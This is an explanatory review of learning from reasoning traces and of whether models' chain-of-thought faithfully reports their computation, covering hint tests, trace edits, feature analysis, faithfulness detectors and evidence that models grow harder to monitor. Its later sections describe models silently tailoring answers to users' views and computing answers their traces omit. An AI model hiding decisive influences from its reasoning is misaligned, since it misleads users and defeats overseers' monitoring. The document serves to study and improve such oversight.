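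Familiar wording may also help. Suppose a model would continue a worked addition with "carry the 1" with probability 0.5 and with "regroup ten ones as a ten" with probability 0.01. Both describe the same operation, but the penalty under the cloning formula is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 for the first and −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 for the second. Training on the second phrase requires a large change to the model's wording, even if the model can already carry correctly. At the start of training on MATH, the average penalty per token was 0.86 for human solutions and 0.57 for correct model-written ones.

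The paraphrasing experiment supports this explanation. Chandra and colleagues asked the larger model to reword the human solutions without adding details or making mistakes. This raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MATH from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with correct model-written solutions. However, by the researchers' measure, rewording made the text only about 3% less surprising to the model, so familiarity may not fully explain the gain.

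Familiar wording can't make up for bad reasoning. The researchers had the larger model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The starting penalty for these was 0.59, almost the same as for good solutions. But Gemma-2-2B scored only 8% on MATH after training on them, compared with 23% after training on the good ones. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the good solutions with flawed ones, Gemma scored 18%. Correct answers also mattered more on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Training on traces with correct answers gave a score of 36%, compared with 16% for traces with wrong answers.

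### Learning from its own traces

If familiar text is easier to learn from, a model's own traces should be especially good training data. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this while training a reasoning model to write shorter traces. They trained one copy on its own traces and another on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The first copy scored higher on two math contests, with 50.0% against 43.3% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% against 26.7% on HMMT 2025.

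Each contest has only 30 problems, so the first difference amounts to two problems and the second to eight. Another copy, also trained on outside traces, scored 46.6% and 50.0%, close to the scores of the copy trained on its own traces. On AIME, the model had scored 73.3% before this training, so training on either kind of trace lowered its score. The experiment suggests that a stronger demonstrator isn't always a better one, but it is too small to show how often a model's own traces would work better.

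Another reason to expect a model's own traces to help is that they contain more of the situations it will face. This should reduce the covariate shift that made Hu and Clune's agent stick to a bad plan.

### What this means for imitating people

Human solutions may do poorly as training data even if human thinking is a good example to follow. The solutions in MATH and GSM8K are finished explanations written for readers, so Chandra and colleagues compared two kinds of written explanation. Recordings of people thinking aloud would be closer to human thinking, but they differ more from the text that models usually write.

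Developers who want the most capable model have good reason to paraphrase human solutions, drop the middle of long traces, or use traces written by a model instead, but these choices can remove what was particular to the person. A model that rewords a pupil's work might replace an unusual shortcut with an equally correct standard method, or fix a mistake that would have revealed how the pupil thinks. Training on the reworded work could make a model more capable but less accurate at imitating the pupil.

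Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned a person's method, because training on swapped traces can raise accuracy too. A better test would use a demonstrator whose method leads to recognizable mistakes. The pupil who never reset the carry to zero would answer 1345 to 328 + 917, instead of 1245. Researchers could train one model on many of that pupil's worked sums, and a second on the same sums and answers but with each sum's working taken from another sum. If only the first model gives 1345 on this new sum, it learned something from the pupil's steps that it couldn't get from the answers alone. If both do, the answers were enough to teach the mistake, and the result is weak evidence about whether either model follows the pupil's steps.

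## Whether a model's reasoning trace reports its actual computation

A model trained on that pupil's sums might write out every uncleared carry but compute 1345 some other way. Its trace would then be a poor account of its own computation, even though it imitates the pupil's working well. The same problem arises when the demonstrator is a model, and developers now train many models on other models' traces. If those traces don't accurately show how the first model found its answers, the learners are practicing steps that the demonstrator may not have used.

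### What a faithful trace needs

Suppose a user asks for 38 + 47 and adds, "I got 85." The model writes out the column addition and answers 85. For this trace to be fully faithful, the written steps have to influence the answer. They also have to describe what the model computed, since extra tokens can help just by giving a model room for more calculation, whatever their content. And they have to include anything decisive. If the model would have answered differently without the user's remark, a trace that omits the remark is incomplete.

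Whether a trace reports the model's actual computation doesn't depend on how convincing its steps are. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) and utility (whether it helps them do something). Ana's equation for 5 and 7 was plausible and useful, but she wrote it after she had the answer.

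A reasoning trace can leave out part of a model's computation even when the model can't reach the answer without the trace. Some researchers have argued that such a trace is safe to rely on, because the intermediate results have to pass through the text, where a reader can see them. Suppose, though, that a model scoring loan applications has to write out each applicant's income and debts to calculate a ratio, and also marks down people from certain neighborhoods without writing that down. Deleting the arithmetic would ruin its scores, and the trace describes the arithmetic correctly, but a reader would not learn about the neighborhoods. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) presents experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families in which traces failed to reveal what a reader needed to know, even though the models needed them to reach the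 answer.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. They arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. Models often switched to (A) when it was wrong, and they justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In most hint tests, researchers still ask the same question with and without a hint, and if the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace mentions it.

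Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*…, tested 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives a cue about the user's political views. The cue is either a summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. The same text appears either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call the model appears to have made.

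One language model then read each trace without the answer and judged whether it stated a decision to tailor the response to the user. In a separate pass, it read the answer without the trace and judged whether the answer took the user's side. This gives two rates:

stated rate = answers that follow the preference and whose trace states the decision ÷ all answers that follow it

silent rate = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − stated rate)

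If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the traces for 20 of those state the decision, the stated rate is 20/50 = 0.4 and the silent rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

All 15 models had a lower stated rate when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, with a gap ranging from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The stated rate was also lower when models had to infer the preference. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07. Asking them to credit their sources narrowed the gap for seven models, but for one of them, Qwen 3.5, this was mostly because silent tailoring became more common when the cue came from the user. A model that passes a hint test when the hint is in the user's message could therefore do badly when the same hint is in a search result.

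The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. A second judging model found the same differences but gave every model a higher stated rate. Some answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence. Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference in each condition, and a model that takes a side will sometimes take the user's. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model stayed uncommitted without the cue, which should remove many coincidences but probably not all. If models paid less attention to tool results, coincidences would be more common in that condition, and part of the gap would come from cases in which the model made no decision to follow the user's views that its trace could have reported.

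A more basic objection is that leaving out a hint makes a trace incomplete, not false. The model may have relied on every argument it wrote down and also been influenced by the user's views. A hint that raises the probability of an answer from 0.45 to 0.55 can change which answer the model gives, even though most of the support for that answer came from elsewhere. To show that the written arguments were a sham, researchers would have to show that they made no difference to the answer, which a hint test doesn't do. Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that the model used it. A model might politely acknowledge a user's "I got 85" and then add the numbers itself anyway.

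### Changing or cutting the steps

Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered models' reasoning traces to see whether the answers changed. For example, in the trace "8 + 7 = 15, write 5, carry 1, 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so 85", a researcher can change "carry 1" to "carry 2", delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model then writes 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 and answers 95, the written carry influenced the answer. The researcher can also cut the trace after "8 + 7 = 15" and ask for the answer immediately. If the answer is still 85, the model didn't need to write the remaining steps. Lanham and colleagues found that how much models relied on their traces varied widely between tasks.

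An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If a model is adding 38 and 47 and its trace is edited to say "carry 2", it may still answer 85 because it ignored the step, or because it used the step and corrected the mistake. A model that answers correctly from a shortened trace might also have used the full one if it had been there, just as someone who can add 38 and 47 mentally may still look at the columns when they are on the page. And a model's reaction to an edited trace may reveal little about how it treats its own text, because it would never have written "carry 2" there.

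A changed answer is better evidence, but only of influence. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, go further by asking whether a model depends on the steps that its trace presents as support. For each step and for the answer, they identify the earlier steps that logically support it. They then measure how much the model's prediction also depends on other steps:

unfaithful share = information from steps outside the logical support ÷ information from all earlier steps

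Suppose the trace for 38 + 47 includes the line "the user got 85" among the column sums. The answer follows from the sums alone. If the sums supply 1.5 bits of information about the model's answer and the line about the user supplies another 0.5, the unfaithful share for the answer is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%. The trace would pass a simple test of whether it mentions the hint, but it misrepresents what the model's answer depends on.

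On math problems and questions that require combining several facts, a higher share for the answer was consistently associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions. The share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer is weak evidence that its trace is faithful. The measure covers only the model's dependence on written steps, so it would not detect a shortcut that the model never writes down.

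Another test is whether a trace helps a reader predict what the model will do next. If a trace shows the model never resetting the carry to zero, a reader should expect it to answer 1345 for 328 + 917. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes this test on models trained to reason more briefly. Their traces mostly became less helpful for predicting answers to related questions, but the models acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before. Where traces did reveal less about such influences, the loss was greater the more training had shortened the traces.

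### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Editing a trace doesn't affect what the model already knows. A model asked whether whales are warm-blooded might write, "Whales are mammals. Mammals are warm-blooded. So yes." Deleting the first sentence probably won't change the answer, because the model still has that fact in its weights. It may have used the fact internally. In that case, the trace is a fair description of the computation even though the written sentence had no effect on the answer.

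Tutek and colleagues (2025) test whether a model's answer depends on a step in its reasoning trace. They adjust the model's weights to weaken the knowledge behind that step, while trying to leave everything else unchanged, and then ask the question again. If the model now says that whales are not warm-blooded, its original answer depended on the fact cited in that step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*.

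It is hard to make a model forget only one fact. Weakening "whales are mammals" may damage other knowledge about whales, so the answer could change for a reason unrelated to that step. The answer could also stay the same because the model has another route to it, such as knowing that whales nurse their young, even if the model used the mammal fact before the researchers removed it. Even if no other knowledge is damaged, a changed answer shows only that the model used the fact, not that it went through the steps in the written order.

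### Comparing the trace with internal activity

Researchers can also look at the signals inside a network while it answers. These signals are long lists of unlabeled numbers, so researchers often translate them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This second network rewrites the numbers as a set of *features*, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as mammals.

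Wang and colleagues use these features to ask whether the concepts active after a model reads its own trace are also the ones behind its direct answer. For the whale question, the test would go as follows:

1. Ask for a direct answer, and record which features are active when the model gives it.
2. Have the model write a trace, and record the features active when it answers with the trace in view.
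3. Find the features that were active both times.
4. Remove these shared features from the direct run and measure how much less likely the answer becomes.

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the direct answer relied heavily on concepts that were also active after the trace. A drop near zero would suggest that those concepts contributed little to the answer.

Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the shared features had nearly as much effect as removing the same number of the most active ones, while removing random features that were not shared had almost none. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, when 50% would mean no relationship. Two runs can therefore involve many of the same concepts without those concepts producing the answer. Some concepts with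 a large effect also never appeared in the written trace.

They tested only questions the model answered the same way with and without a trace. This avoids confusing faithfulness with the benefit of extra reasoning, but it leaves out problems the model can solve only with a trace, where a reader has the most reason to care about the trace. The test also covers only concepts the autoencoder has learned to pick out, and something it missed could matter just as much.

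Internal signals can also be used to train a detector on traces already labeled faithful or unfaithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one called VERITAS. It translates the model's internal state into words at many points in the trace and many layers of the network, then compares the pattern with those of the labeled traces. In unfaithful traces, words connected with the problem faded early, and words for explaining and reporting took over.

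The table shows how well several methods identified unfaithful traces from a Qwen3 model. The scores are balanced accuracy averaged over five sets of questions, and guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the trace | 0.58 |
| Cut the trace and ask for the answer early | 0.61 |
| Track the answer's probability through the trace | 0.66 |
| VERITAS | 0.75 |

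Reading the trace was barely better than guessing, and the test based on cutting the trace did only slightly better. VERITAS was clearly the best, but it would still misjudge one in four traces if half were faithful and half unfaithful. Its scores also depend on the benchmark's labels, which nobody can check against a model's true computation. A detector can succeed by finding signals that usually accompany unfaithful traces, even if those signals play no part in producing the answer.

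### Solving problems without visible steps

Traces have been easiest to trust on problems that models couldn't solve without them. Models have had to write down intermediate results when a problem was long enough, but they can now solve increasingly long problems without doing so. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Gould, Ward and colleagues tested frontier models on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. They report that the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in human working time, has doubled roughly every year.

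The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has tracked how much models' reasoning and actions reveal to an observer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved math problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

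These figures estimate how hard the problems are for people, and they show only what a model can do when it has to answer without a trace. GPT-6 Astra may still use every step when it does write a trace. But at least for problems up to this level, it no longer needs the steps, so writing them doesn't guarantee that it uses them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and certain design changes improve a model's ability to reason without a trace. OpenAI measures pretraining by *perplexity*, which is lower in better-pretrained models. A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make it easier for a model to control what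 its trace contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how much a trace reveals, but concludes that traces will become less informative as models improve. OpenAI had been more optimistic about a year earlier in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which rated most frontier reasoning models as fairly monitorable.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two improve together and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. If the relationship holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because predicting text well is the whole aim of pretraining. It is less clear how much of the change comes from perplexity itself, since newer models usually differ from older ones in several ways at once.

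*Latent reasoning* could remove written steps altogether, because the model passes lists of numbers instead of words from one step to the next. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reason this way with models that reason in words, and tried to detect when each had relied on a hint. Their success depended less on the form of reasoning than on the task and on how much of the model's internal activity they could see. It mattered, for instance, how tightly a task's right answer constrains the reasoning behind it. It is hard to justify a wrong sum without a visible mistake, but someone can write a sensible argument for either side of a county board's vote. Losing the written steps may therefore hinder monitoring less than it seems, but only for someone who can see the model's internal activity.

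Outsiders rarely have that access, and often can't see the full trace either. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information, including outside access to raw traces and scores on a range of faithfulness tests. At least one developer provided each kind of information, but none provided all five. Most of the results came from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

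OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its traces were still readable and informative. News reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets it do more reasoning before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw traces and enough detail about a model's design to check whether the model still needs the traces. Developers hesitate partly because competitors could train their own models on them. The experiments with swapped and reconstructed traces suggest that this training could help a competitor even if the traces were unfaithful. An outside evaluator who wanted to know how the model reached its answers, however, would need accurate traces.
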